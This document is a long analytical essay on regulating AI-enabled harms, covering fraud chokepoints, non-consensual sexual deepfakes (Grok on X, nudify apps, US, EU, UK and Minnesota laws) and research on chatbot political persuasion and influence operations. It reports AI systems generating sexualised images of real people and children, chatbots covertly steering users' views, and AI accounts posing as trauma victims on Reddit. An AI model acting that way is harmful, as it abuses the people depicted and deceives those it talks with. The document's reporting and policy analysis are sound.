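The money frozen that year came to only about 3% of all reported losses. Most of the rest was out of reach, because the victim had paid in cryptocurrency or reported the fraud too late. Cryptocurrency has chokepoints too, since criminals eventually need an exchange or a broker to turn it into ordinary money. In May 2025 the US Treasury moved to cut Huione Group off from the American financial system, accusing the Cambodian company of laundering at least $4 billion. That same month, the messaging service Telegram closed the group's online marketplace, where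 scammers had bought money laundering and other services. Many of the sellers soon moved to a rival marketplace. Moving causes criminals some trouble, but regulators who rely on chokepoints have to keep finding the new ones.

They also have to decide how much to inconvenience everybody else. Britain now lets a bank hold a suspicious payment for up to 72 hours longer than the normal limit while it investigates. That may give a pensioner who believes her grandson is in jail enough time to telephone him. But an honest family buying a house may need to make the same kind of large, urgent and unusual transfer, and the delay could lose them the purchase.

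## Sexual images made without consent: from rare skill to one click

A law on fake naked pictures does the most good if it stops them before anyone sees them. Once classmates have passed round such a picture of a schoolgirl, deleting every copy cannot undo the harm, whereas a bank that freezes a fraudulent payment in time can return the money.

Long before AI, people faked nude photographs by pasting a face on to another body, first with scissors and later with editing software. A convincing fake took practice and often hours of work. That didn't protect film stars very well, because some fans were willing to put in the time, but hardly anyone would do the same to fake a picture of a neighbour or a girl in the next class.

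### How the work disappeared

*How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) begins its history in December 2017, when Reddit users used a face-swapping program to put famous women's faces into pornography. Such programs took technical expertise to use and gave uneven results. "Undressing" apps soon made such images easier to produce. One, DeepNude, had more than 95,000 active users. It could not produce images of men because its developers had trained it only on pictures of women.

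Today's "nudify" services turn a single ordinary photograph, such as a yearbook portrait, into a realistic naked image within minutes, and the customer needs no skill. There is no reliable count of these services, but Ding and colleagues describe a fast-growing trade worth many millions of dollars. People can also download image models and adapt them to depict a particular person. In "Deepfakes on Demand" (2025), Will Hawkins and colleagues found almost 35,000 of these adapted models, which had been downloaded nearly 15 million times.

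In December 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI removed most of the remaining effort of making these images by letting users of the social network X edit pictures with its chatbot, Grok. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, divide the older process into four steps. An abuser had to find a capable tool, obtain and upload a photograph, generate the fake in private, and publish it somewhere else. On X the photograph was often already there, and Grok posted its answer in the same public thread as the request, so a one-line reply to a woman's post could complete all four steps.

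Grok generated about 4.6 million images between 29 December and 9 January, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, used a random sample of 20,000 to estimate how many were sexualised. The New York Times (2026) made a more conservative count. Fontana and colleagues collected their sample later in the winter, after X had restricted the feature.

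| Count | Period | What it covers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The New York Times | Nine days around New Year | Sexualised images of women | At least 1.8 million, or 41% of Grok's image posts |
| CCDH | 29 December to 9 January | Sexualised images of men, women or children | About 3 million, or 65% of images |
| Fontana and colleagues | 19 February to 27 March | Conversations in which Grok sexualised a real person without consent | About 1,500 in a sample of 50,000, or 3% |

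Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* points out that the CCDH did not look at users' requests or try to establish consent. The CCDH's total therefore includes some pictures that people requested of themselves. Its estimate of 23,000 sexualised images of children is also less certain than it looks, because it extrapolates from only about 100 pictures in the sample. But even the lower newspaper count is very large for nine days.

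X's restrictions may explain some of the fall to 3%. The company limited the feature to paying users in early January and blocked more requests a few days later. But the three counts use definitions too different to measure the restrictions' effect. The restrictions did not end the abuse, which continued throughout the five weeks that Fontana and colleagues studied. About 81% of the targets in their sample appeared to be women or girls, and almost a quarter were private individuals, the people the old barrier had protected best.

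The broadest figure for children comes from a UNICEF study in 11 countries, where at least 1.2 million children had their pictures turned into sexual deepfakes in 2025, according to Heinz and Batista Cabanas in *How the EU plans to ban non-consensual ‘nudifier apps’*. The estimate relies on what children told researchers, so it leaves out any who never found out. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds child abuse material online and gets it removed, reported 3,440 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, compared with 13 in 2024. That increase of more than 26,000% is so large mostly because there were so few videos in 2024, and the charity counts only what its analysts find. Still, the figures show how quickly offenders began making videos once the models could produce them.

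The evidence that measured harm rose is better for these images than for fraud. Each image wrongs the person in it as soon as someone shares it, whereas a phishing email harms no one if everyone ignores it.

### A gap in the wording

Lawmakers had two reasons to act, which public debate often merges. One was that many statutes covered only real photographs. When American states banned "revenge porn" in the 2010s, legislators were thinking of former partners who published private pictures. Those laws fit fakes badly, because the body in a fake belongs to somebody else or to nobody, and the picture reveals nothing private. Even with the image and the culprit's confession, a prosecutor could have no offence to charge.

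That gap in wording would be a problem even if there were only one fake picture in the country. A legislature can close it by changing a definition, without having to show that AI has made the harm more common. Britain did this for child abuse images in 1994, when Parliament extended a 1978 Act to "pseudo-photographs", including computer-made images that look like photographs. Prosecutors can still use that wording against AI images.

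The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, closed the gap in American federal law. It covers real, altered and AI-generated pictures, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Starts Enforcing the TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2026). Its definition of a fake names AI, but also includes ordinary software and any other technological means, so an offender gains nothing by changing tools. The fake must be realistic enough that a reasonable viewer could not tell it from an authentic picture. Publishing a carefully retouched photograph is therefore the same crime as publishing a version made by Grok. Although the Act names AI, it is close to technology-neutral, so supporters of the equal-treatment principle should have little objection to it.

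The criminal part applies to people who publish these images or threaten to. Since 19 May 2026, the Act has also applied to websites and apps that host users' posts. According to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), they must let people request removal and must take down the image and its known copies within 48 hours of a valid request, or face a penalty of $53,088 per violation.

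Platforms probably needed this pressure. Fontana and colleagues cite a 2024 audit in which researchers reported non-consensual sexual images to X. Ordinary reports led to no removals within three weeks, while reports claiming copyright infringement led to fast removals. X evidently could remove the images, and did so when a complaint had legal force.

The most visible enforcement so far is a set of warnings the FTC sent in May to 12 nudify websites, threatening them with civil penalties, according to JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites* (2026). In its letter, the FTC complained that the site gave people no way to request the removal of images, but added that this was not a formal finding. The removal duty applies to such a site only as a host of images, not as a producer of them, so the owner could meet it by adding a complaint form and carry on selling. In September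 the FTC published *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), which gives victims instructions for cases where a platform has missed the 48-hour deadline.

An early study by Cuevas and Ribeiro (2026), summarised by Fontana and colleagues, found that a new American regulation did not suppress activity on three forums where people make these images. Three forums cannot represent everyone, and a law may deter a nervous teenager even if it has no effect on committed forum members. Police have, however, arrested several people for using Grok to make child abuse images, in some cases after X reported them, according to *csam*, a page of posts on the blog Techdirt (Masnick, Beadon and Pfefferkorn, 2026).

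### More pictures than anyone can report

The other reason for new law was scale. The CCDH estimated that Grok made an average of 190 sexualised images a minute between 29 December and 9 January. At that rate, it would have made almost 550,000 more in the 48 hours that a platform has to remove one. The victim also has to find the picture before she can report it. The platform must then look for copies of that picture, but if somebody makes a new fake from the same photograph, she has to find and report that one too.

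Closing individual sites and groups has much the same weakness. When Reddit banned its main deepfake community in 2018, the group had over 90,000 subscribers, and many of them moved to a dedicated website, MrDeepFakes. Prosecutors can't easily make up for this, because many offenders are anonymous or abroad, and some are the victims' 14-year-old classmates, whom few people would want to imprison.

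Some of the damage may also be new in kind, in McKenna and Hartzog's sense. Ding and colleagues describe victims who withdraw from the internet for fear of more abuse. Once anyone can turn any photograph into a nude, women who have never been targets also have a reason to stop posting. This could discourage women from entering politics. In 2024 the American Sunlight Project, a research group, found fake sexual images of 26 members of Congress, 25 of them women. It is much harder to count the women who decided not to stand for office or put up a profile picture because of this risk.

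No change to a definition would solve this problem. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, told Heinz and Batista Cabanas that legislators were "going against the technology itself" because "we cannot enforce human behaviour here".

### Europe's ban on the systems

A 2024 EU directive on violence against women had already dealt with much of the gap in wording by requiring member states to make it a crime to share sexual deepfakes without consent. The ban on systems came later and in a hurry. The European Commission's November 2025 proposal to change the AI Act did not include it, and national governments added it in March 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Negotiators agreed on the text on 7 May, and it has applied since 2 December.

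The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) deals with two kinds of material. One is realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, made without explicit consent. The other is child sexual abuse material. For both, it prohibits

- supplying an AI system whose purpose is to make the material;
- supplying any other AI system that can foreseeably and repeatedly make it, without significant technical modification, unless the provider has reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent this and to correct misuse;
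- using any AI system for the purpose of making it.

The first prohibition covers nudify apps. The second matters more for a product like Grok, which people use mostly for other things. Its provider might filter the training data, train the model to refuse, check pictures before releasing them and detect repeat offenders. These safeguards have to match the state of the art and demonstrably reduce the risk. A company that has taken reasonable care does not break the rule just because one user gets around its safeguards, but it may if it then ignores reports of how that was done. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

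This rule is specific to AI. Somebody who fakes the same picture by hand is subject to criminal law but not to the AI Act. The distinction makes sense because a provider of an AI system can stop thousands of pictures with one filter, while the maker of a paintbrush or a simple photo editor has no comparable control. The definition is also harder to escape than that of an autodialler, because anyone avoiding AI has to retouch by hand, which restores most of the old practical barrier.

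Belgium's digital minister backed the ban, which people called the "Grok amendment", but it doesn't cover partly nude pictures in which no intimate parts are visible. Many of Grok's most notorious pictures put women in bikinis. In the sample that Fontana and colleagues studied, 42% of the abusive conversations involved removing clothes or increasing nudity, and 54% involved changing the person into a sexualised outfit (some involved both). The ban may therefore exclude a good part of what caused the outcry, although privacy and platform law could still apply.

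The legislators had a reasonable reason for drawing the line there. A clothes shop that lets customers try on swimwear virtually makes the same kind of edit, and a regulator would struggle to say when a swimsuit image becomes abusive. A line based on body parts is easier to apply, but a provider can comply with it while its chatbot still produces images that humiliate women in public.

### Britain's offences

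Britain first targeted the people who make and share the images. In England and Wales, sharing an intimate image without consent, whether real or a realistic fake, has been a specific offence since early 2024. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 added offences of creating a fake intimate image of an adult and of asking someone else to create one. Ministers brought these offences into force in early 2026, after the Grok episode.

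The new offences cover a man who makes a naked picture of a colleague and keeps it on his phone. The Take It Down Act applies to him only if he publishes the picture or threatens to. Ding and colleagues complain that several American state laws punish the "creator" of an image without making clear who that is when one company trains the model, another runs the app and a user types the request. Under the British offence of asking for such an image, a prosecutor can charge the user without having to decide who created it.

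Both offences still require the police to find an offender, so they do more to fix the law's wording than to address the scale of the harm. The British government seems to have reached the same conclusion as the EU. Its Crime and Policing Bill proposed making it an offence to supply nudification tools or to possess AI models designed to generate child abuse images.

### Downloaded models and lawful pictures

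A ban on systems can't remove the models that people have already downloaded. Someone who runs one at home doesn't need an online service, and no company sees what they make. The EU's rule allows for this by requiring only corrections that are reasonable given how a developer released its system, and by excluding results that need significant technical modification. That protects honest developers of open models, but it also means that someone else can remove the safeguards and pass the model on.

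Supporters can reply that most of the growth came from people who would never go to this much trouble. Safeguards that stop only casual users, like the banknote detectors in copiers, may therefore prevent many pictures. I expect this especially in schools, where convenience probably matters more than determination. This is less reassuring for a woman whose former partner is obsessive and technically skilled, because a single picture is enough to hurt her.

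The EU's rule leaves room for most lawful uses. It does not cover medical imaging with the patient's consent, pictures of people who can't be identified, or nude art that isn't realistic. Police work and safety testing on child abuse material remain possible where national law allows them. A service that makes nude pictures of consenting adults may operate if it can reliably collect and demonstrate their consent. A general chatbot usually can't verify consent, so its provider will probably refuse all such requests. Some consenting adults and a few satirists who want realism will lose out, which seems a small, acceptable loss.

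A ban on tools can meet more resistance in the United States, as Minnesota's has. The state's law, in force from 1 August 2026, prohibits website operators, software developers and others from letting users create realistic images of an identifiable person that show an intimate body part not shown in the original. Penalties reach $500,000. xAI sued, arguing that the law restricts free speech. In *nudify*, another page of Techdirt posts, Masnick (2026) expresses no sympathy for the apps but calls the law "ridiculously overbroad".

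A federal judge refused to suspend Minnesota's law in September, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. On 2 October an appeals court suspended it while the case continues, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in xAI lawsuit* (2026). The one-sentence order gave no reasons, so it is little guide to whether the law will survive. A version closer to the EU's, with an explicit test of reasonable safeguards, would be easier to defend as narrowly drawn. But it would still penalise developers for what their users do, and the White House wants Congress to stop states from doing that.

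### Wrongful removals and foreign websites

The Take It Down Act raises a different worry about speech. A platform that ignores a valid request risks a large penalty, while one that removes a lawful picture in good faith faces no liability. Unlike American copyright law, the Act gives the person who posted the picture no formal way to contest its removal. A cautious company will therefore delete a picture before establishing whether the request is valid, especially with only 48 hours to decide.

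Anyone requesting removal must state a good-faith belief that the picture is non-consensual and provide contact details, according to the National Law Review. This is a modest safeguard against false complaints. Moderators can also see whether a picture is sexual, so they should be able to reject a politician's complaint about an ordinary cartoon. Adult performers are most exposed to malicious requests, because moderators can't tell from a picture whether the person in it consented. A right of appeal after removal would help performers without making victims wait.

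Foreign websites are a harder problem for all these laws. The AI Act applies to providers outside the EU if they supply systems there, according to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). But Clearview's unpaid fines show how hard it can be to enforce penalties against a company with no European office. Some governments aren't ready to enforce the ban at home either. In late November, 81 members of the European Parliament complained that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework for doing so, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026). The European Commission will supervise systems built into the largest platforms, so a case against Grok on X would not have to wait for those governments.

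Regulators will probably have more success against small nudify sites by going through the companies that bring them customers and money. Ding and colleagues identify app stores, search engines, advertising platforms and payment processors among the businesses these sites depend on, and American state attorneys general have already written to search engines and payment companies. Pressure on this kind of intermediary hurt the sellers of spam pills. It works better against sites that charge for their pictures than against free software.

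*AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), from the digital rights network EDRi, criticises EU legislators for rushing the ban through and for not dealing with the export of AI systems prohibited within the EU. A European developer who can no longer offer a nudify app in the EU may still be able to sell it in countries with no such ban.

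## Political persuasion: AI conversation at mass scale

Few people defend nudify apps, but democracies depend on persuasion. Trying to change a stranger's vote is lawful, and the stranger may learn something from the attempt. A voter who changes her mind after a one-sided argument often can't point to a lie or a loss, as a fraud victim can. Anyone who wants a rule on AI persuasion therefore has to show that a million persuasive conversations cause some harm that a single one does not.

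Conversation used to be too expensive for most campaigns to rely on. Political scientists have known for years that a ten-minute talk on a doorstep can change attitudes for months. But with a canvasser paid $15 an hour, a 14-minute exchange costs $3.50 in wages, excluding time spent at unanswered doors. The computing for an AI conversation cost about five cents in early 2025, according to Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*.

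### How much personalization adds

Many people fear that AI will learn and exploit each voter's weak spots. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) seemed to confirm this. In the experiment, 900 people each spent about ten minutes debating a question, such as whether pupils should wear uniforms, with either another person or GPT-4. In half of the debates, the opponent received the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had these details, the odds that participants moved towards its side were 81% higher than when they debated a person who didn't have them. The same details did not measurably help human debaters.

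The original article reported a statistically significant difference between GPT-4 with the details and GPT-4 without them, but Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Author Correction*, found an error in that calculation. The details still appear to raise the odds by 49%, but the plausible range runs from a slight fall to more than a doubling. The experiment was too small to show whether personalization helped.

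A much larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), found that it helps a little. In the study, 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. They rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, and a conversation moved their rating by 9.4 points on average. The table shows how much different changes added.

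| Change | Extra persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| Giving the model information about the person, or training it on such information | 0.43 |
| Training the model with ten times as much computing | 1.59 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.29 |
| Having a second model pick the most persuasive of at least 12 draft replies (open models) | 2.32 |
| Using a newer GPT-4o of about the same size, which OpenAI had trained differently | 3.50 |

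The changes that most increased persuasion also made the models produce more checkable claims, and each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested where AI's persuasive advantage comes from. They recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, let them choose the issues and paid them to prepare. AI still moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did. The debaters wrote about 54 words per reply and took 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with debaters who had since trained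 against it. Speed and volume, two of the four changes that people lump together as scale, explain this result much better than personalization does.

That explanation may not fit every model. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two experiments with 19,145 people. Telling GPT-4.1 to rely on information reduced its persuasive effect from 17 points to 13, but the same instruction made some other models more persuasive.

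The experiments also define personalization narrowly. A chatbot that knows nothing about a voter can still answer the objection she raises, which a leaflet cannot. In the 2025 British study, conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a fixed 200-word message. An assistant that remembers a year of a voter's worries might also do better than one that knows only her age and party. But the evidence so far gives little support to rules that treat personal data as the main danger, because a campaign that obeyed a ban on using such data would keep nearly all of the persuasive effect.

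### More claims, fewer of them true

Models became less accurate as they became more persuasive. In the 2025 British study, 81% of the claims were accurate. For the newer GPT-4o, 78% of claims were accurate under most instructions, and 62% were accurate when the researchers told it to use facts and evidence. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people 15.9 points. They also estimated that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

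The falsehoods don't seem to cause the persuasion. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more inaccurate claims but persuaded no better. A model that produces 25 claims quickly probably just gets more of them wrong. In the 2026 experiments, listeners could not tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, and both were about equally persuasive. A campaign would therefore be about as persuasive whether it was careless with the truth or a rule forced it to be careful.

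*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested persuasion about candidates instead of policies, in American, Canadian and Polish elections. A chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland the shift was around 10 points. The chatbots made less accurate claims when they argued for right-wing candidates, as Vargiu and Nai (2025) point out in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025), so the effect may not be the same in an ordinary campaign.

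Only a small part of these effects lasts. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again after five to ten months, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. AI can also change what people do immediately after a conversation. In a separate test, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers raised the average gift by almost 7p, and AI raised it by 21p. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

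Picking the best draft reply made a small open model that can run on a laptop at least as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o. Duties on the developers of frontier models, like those in California's SB 53, would not cover a campaign that used the small model.

### The price of a changed mind

The cost of persuading one voter is the cost of reaching a person divided by the share of those reached who change their minds. In 2025, Chen and colleagues estimated this cost at $100 for online video advertisements and $48 to $74 for chatbots, which suggests that AI is cheaper. In their survey experiments, both raised support for a policy by about 5 percentage points a month or so later. The first, third, fourth and fifth rows below are their estimates, and the other two change one assumption.

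| Method | Cost per person reached | Lasting effect | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertisement, keeping 1% of its survey effect | $0.05 | 0.05 points | $100 |
| Advertisement, keeping 14% | $0.05 | 0.7 points | $7 |
| Chatbot, with people from a paid survey panel | $2.39 | 5 points | $48 |
| Chatbot, with people paid $1 through Facebook-style advertising | $2.64 | 5 points | $53 |
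| Chatbot, with unpaid people from the same kind of advertising | $3.68 | 5 points | $74 |
| Chatbot with the survey panel, keeping 14% | $2.39 | 0.7 points | $341 |

People pay less attention to an advertisement at home than in a survey, so Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts how much of its effect would survive. The median answer was 14%, but the calculation uses the lowest answer, 1%, and assumes that chatbots keep their whole effect. If both keep the same share, advertisements are about 50 to 75 times cheaper than chatbots. The calculation also uses campaign consultants' figure of $0.05, although Google's own prices were a sixth of that or less.

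Better models narrow the gap but don't close it. In the 2026 comparison by Chen and colleagues, AI conversations raised support for an immigration policy by 20 points, and a campaign-style video raised it by 13.5. On the minimum wage, AI conversations were a little over twice as effective as a video. But each conversation cost about 50 times as much to obtain as a video view.

Of the $3.68 that an unpaid conversation cost, five cents paid for the AI's computing and the rest for finding somebody willing to talk. Fraudsters are in a similar position, because AI makes lies cheaper but doesn't reduce the cost of collecting the money. Willing people are also scarce. Of 8,253 people who saw the advertisement offering a dollar, 73 had a conversation in which they wrote at least twice. At that rate, advertising to half of all American adults would produce about 57,000 votes, even if the chatbot kept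 its full effect.

### Getting people to listen

A company that runs a popular chatbot doesn't have to pay for an audience, and it could quietly instruct the chatbot to favour one side. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this kind of persuasion by building their own assistant and recruiting 3,160 people to use it for everyday tasks. For some, the assistant argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally.

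After eight weeks, a hidden campaign had moved participants' attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations. A single open argument with a chatbot on the same subject moved other participants' attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations. If the question had been on a ballot, the hidden campaign would have shifted about 1% of votes and the open conversation 21%.

The chatbot seldom had a chance to bring up basic income, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to encourage it. It did so in 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten participants never saw a mention. People who saw more mentions were no more persuaded, but they rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to recommend it.

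This is the best evidence the sceptics have, because it measures persuasion in something close to ordinary use, but it doesn't rule out harm. The estimate for votes is uncertain enough to include no effect or a shift of almost four points, and if the shift is one point, a chatbot with ten million voting users would move 100,000 votes at almost no cost. The researchers also used only written instructions, and training can make a model more persuasive. A company that tried this would, however, leave evidence in millions of conversations, which Velez and colleagues suggest outside auditors could detect by asking the chatbot the same questions over time.

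Foreign influence campaigns have to find an audience too, and they often fail. During the 2016 American election, Russia's Internet Research Agency employed hundreds of people in a project that cost more than $1.25 million a month. Gregory Eady and colleagues later found that 1% of the Twitter users they studied accounted for 70% of exposure to the agency's posts. They found no measurable link between exposure and changes in attitudes or voting.

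AI removes much of the cost of paying staff. OpenAI described two recent examples in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that an Iranian group used ChatGPT to write batches of social media comments, which attracted few likes, views or replies. The group did better with an old method, inventing seven journalists and placing nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets.

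A Russian group had more success. It ran a fake research centre in Latin America, whose local staff apparently didn't know whom they worked for, and used ChatGPT to forge leaked documents. Some of its false claims spread far enough that officials had to deny them. It was the first operation OpenAI had disrupted that reached Category 5 on its impact scale, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). But the group mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to its superiors, and OpenAI thought both campaigns closely resembled those from before AI. AI seems to have added little to the risk here beyond saving the group some office work. The campaigns' effect on voters is also hard to know. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, accepts that AI can increase the quantity and improve the quality of foreign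 campaigns but treats their influence on public opinion as an open question.

### Faking a crowd

All of these experiments measure how well one speaker persuades one listener. People are also influenced by what everyone else seems to think. In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked students which of three lines matched a fourth, after actors posing as students had given the same wrong answer. With one actor, students nearly always answered correctly. With two, they gave the wrong answer about 14% of the time, and with three, 32%. Adding more actors made little difference.

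A single false sign of popularity online can also attract real support. Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor gave one fake upvote to randomly chosen new comments on a news website, and reported in 2013 that this raised the comments' final scores by 25% on average because later readers added real upvotes.

Daniel Thilo Schroeder and colleagues argued in "How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy" (2026) that AI agents could exploit this by running thousands of accounts that remember their histories, write differently from each other and appear to reach the same opinion independently. The case for calling this different in kind, in McKenna and Hartzog's sense, is much stronger than it is for persuasive conversation. A single fake supporter adds only one opinion, but a few hundred can mislead people about what their neighbours believe, even if every argument they post is true.

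AI isn't necessary for this either. When the FCC asked for comments on its internet rules in 2017, it received about 22 million, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. One college student had sent 7.7 million under invented names. Investigators caught many of the fakes because they repeated the same text or came in bulk. Language models make the repetition easy to avoid.

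Researchers at the University of Zurich showed that AI-run accounts can pass as real people. Over several months ending in 2025, they secretly posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments in a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. The accounts' personas included a trauma counsellor and a rape victim. Users credited the accounts more than 100 times with changing their views. The forum's moderators were furious, and the researchers did not publish the study.

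There is still no good measurement of how a swarm affects an election. Asch's findings may not carry over online, because his students sat in a room with the people who disagreed with them, while a reader can scroll past strangers. The Iranian comments also suggest that a fake crowd may reach no one. There is a strong argument for treating fake agreement as a new harm, but only weak evidence that AI has made it common.

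### Laws on election deepfakes

American legislators have mostly regulated realistic fakes of candidates rather than AI conversation. A Public Citizen campaigner quoted in IANS's *US lawmakers move to ban deceptive AI ads* (2026) counts about 30 states with laws against deceptive AI in elections. There have been fewer fakes like the Biden call in New Hampshire, the usual example, than many people expected. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 uses of AI in elections around the world in 2024 and found that half had no deceptive intent. They thought people could have made most of the deceptive ones cheaply without AI.

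In 2024, California passed two of the strictest laws. AB 2839 let candidates and others sue anyone who maliciously distributed a deceptive image, video or recording of a candidate in the 120 days before an election. It covered anything digitally made or altered, with or without AI. A parody had to carry a label in text as large as any other in the video. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody advertisement with a clone of Kamala Harris's voice, sued because the label would have filled the video's whole screen.

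A federal judge suspended most of AB 2839 within weeks and struck it down in August 2025 for violating the First Amendment, the American constitution's protection of free speech. He thought California could have relied on narrower measures, such as existing defamation law and public rebuttal. The same month he also struck down AB 2655, which required large platforms to remove or label such fakes, because it conflicted with Section 230, the federal law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. Section 230 can therefore block a state law that regulates platforms even if that law respects free speech.

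The judge's alternatives would be too slow against a fake released days before an election. California therefore had a sound reason to want a faster remedy, but a judge who decides in a hurry is also more likely to suppress a joke.

Senator Adam Schiff and Representative Ro Khanna reintroduced the AI Ads Act in July 2026. Existing law forbids a candidate's campaign from fraudulently posing as another candidate or party on a matter that is damaging to them. The bill would extend this ban to content made wholly or partly with AI. That extension may add very little, because the Federal Election Commission decided in 2024 that the ban applies whatever technology a campaign uses. The bill's other changes would do more, and Congress could pass them without mentioning AI. According to IANS, the bill would cover anyone who falsely claims to act for a candidate, and would drop the requirement that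 the matter be damaging.

### Why naming the tool is risky in American courts

When an American law restricts speech because of what it says, the government usually has to show that the law serves a compelling interest and restricts no more speech than necessary. Few laws survive this test, which still applies when a law bans speech only because it is false. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals, and federal appeals courts have since struck down state bans on false statements in campaigns. A technology-neutral ban on political lies would therefore fail too.

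Naming the tool also makes a law look arbitrary. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to children. The justices held that free speech protections apply to new media as they do to old, and asked why the state had ignored violent cartoons and films. A judge could ask why a state bans an AI video of a candidate but permits the same scene with an actor. The state would need evidence that the AI version does more harm, but experiments so far have mostly tested written arguments, not faked recordings.

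Justifying a restriction by the quantity of AI conversations is no safer. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court rejected limits on campaign spending and called the idea of restricting some speakers to strengthen others "wholly foreign to the First Amendment". A state that capped AI conversations because one candidate could afford more of them would be restricting speech for the reason the Court rejected.

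Some narrower rules are more likely to survive in court. The Supreme Court has said it does not doubt that states may prohibit messages intended to mislead people about how to vote, and such a ban need not mention AI. In 1949 the Court also let a city ban loud and raucous sound trucks, whatever their message. Robocall restrictions similarly aim to protect people from interruption. That aim offers little support for restricting a chatbot that a voter has chosen to open.

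### Europe's narrower ban and wider disclosure

The EU's AI Act has banned manipulative AI since February 2025, but not persuasive AI in general. To apply the ban, a regulator must show that a system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, that these seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and that the result is likely to cause significant harm. The ban probably doesn't cover a chatbot that openly supplies 25 mostly accurate claims. It might cover one that posed as a voter's neighbour, though the regulator would still have to explain why a changed vote is a significant harm.

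Systems intended to influence how people vote also count as high-risk under the Act, so duties such as risk management and human oversight will apply to them from December 2027.

A separate, technology-neutral EU law has covered political advertising since October 2025. Every paid advertisement must name its sponsor and the amount paid, and advertisers need a person's consent before using their personal data to target them. Google and Meta responded by ending political advertising in the EU. That reduced the targeting, but it also deprived small parties of a cheap way to reach voters. A popular chatbot can still discuss politics with anyone who asks.

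### What a label tells a voter

Both the EU and some American states rely on disclosure. The AI Act requires chatbots to disclose that they are machines, unless this is obvious. A 2018 California law forbids using a bot to influence a vote while misleading the voter about its artificial identity. These rules don't restrict the argument itself, so they are easier to defend in court than a ban. But voters don't seem to find an argument weaker when they know a machine made it. In one experiment, Chen and colleagues had the same chatbot present itself as human to some people and as AI to others, and it was equally persuasive to both groups. Isabel Gallegos and colleagues found the same in 2025 with labels on written policy messages.

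Knowing which side a chatbot is on helps more. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, had ChatGPT try to correct people's misconceptions about economics. Telling people beforehand that it was biased against their party reduced its effect by about a quarter. The chatbot was defending the consensus among economists, so the warning made good information less persuasive. Awareness also leaves most of the effect in place. The participants who had an open argument about basic income saw very clearly that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, but it still shifted their views.

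Labels can also hurt candidates who use AI harmlessly. Scott Babwah Brennen and colleagues at New York University found in 2024 that viewers thought worse of candidates whose advertisements carried an AI label, even when the advertisements did not use AI to deceive. A labeling rule would therefore hurt a campaign that used AI to tidy up a background, but not one that hired an actor to mislead people.

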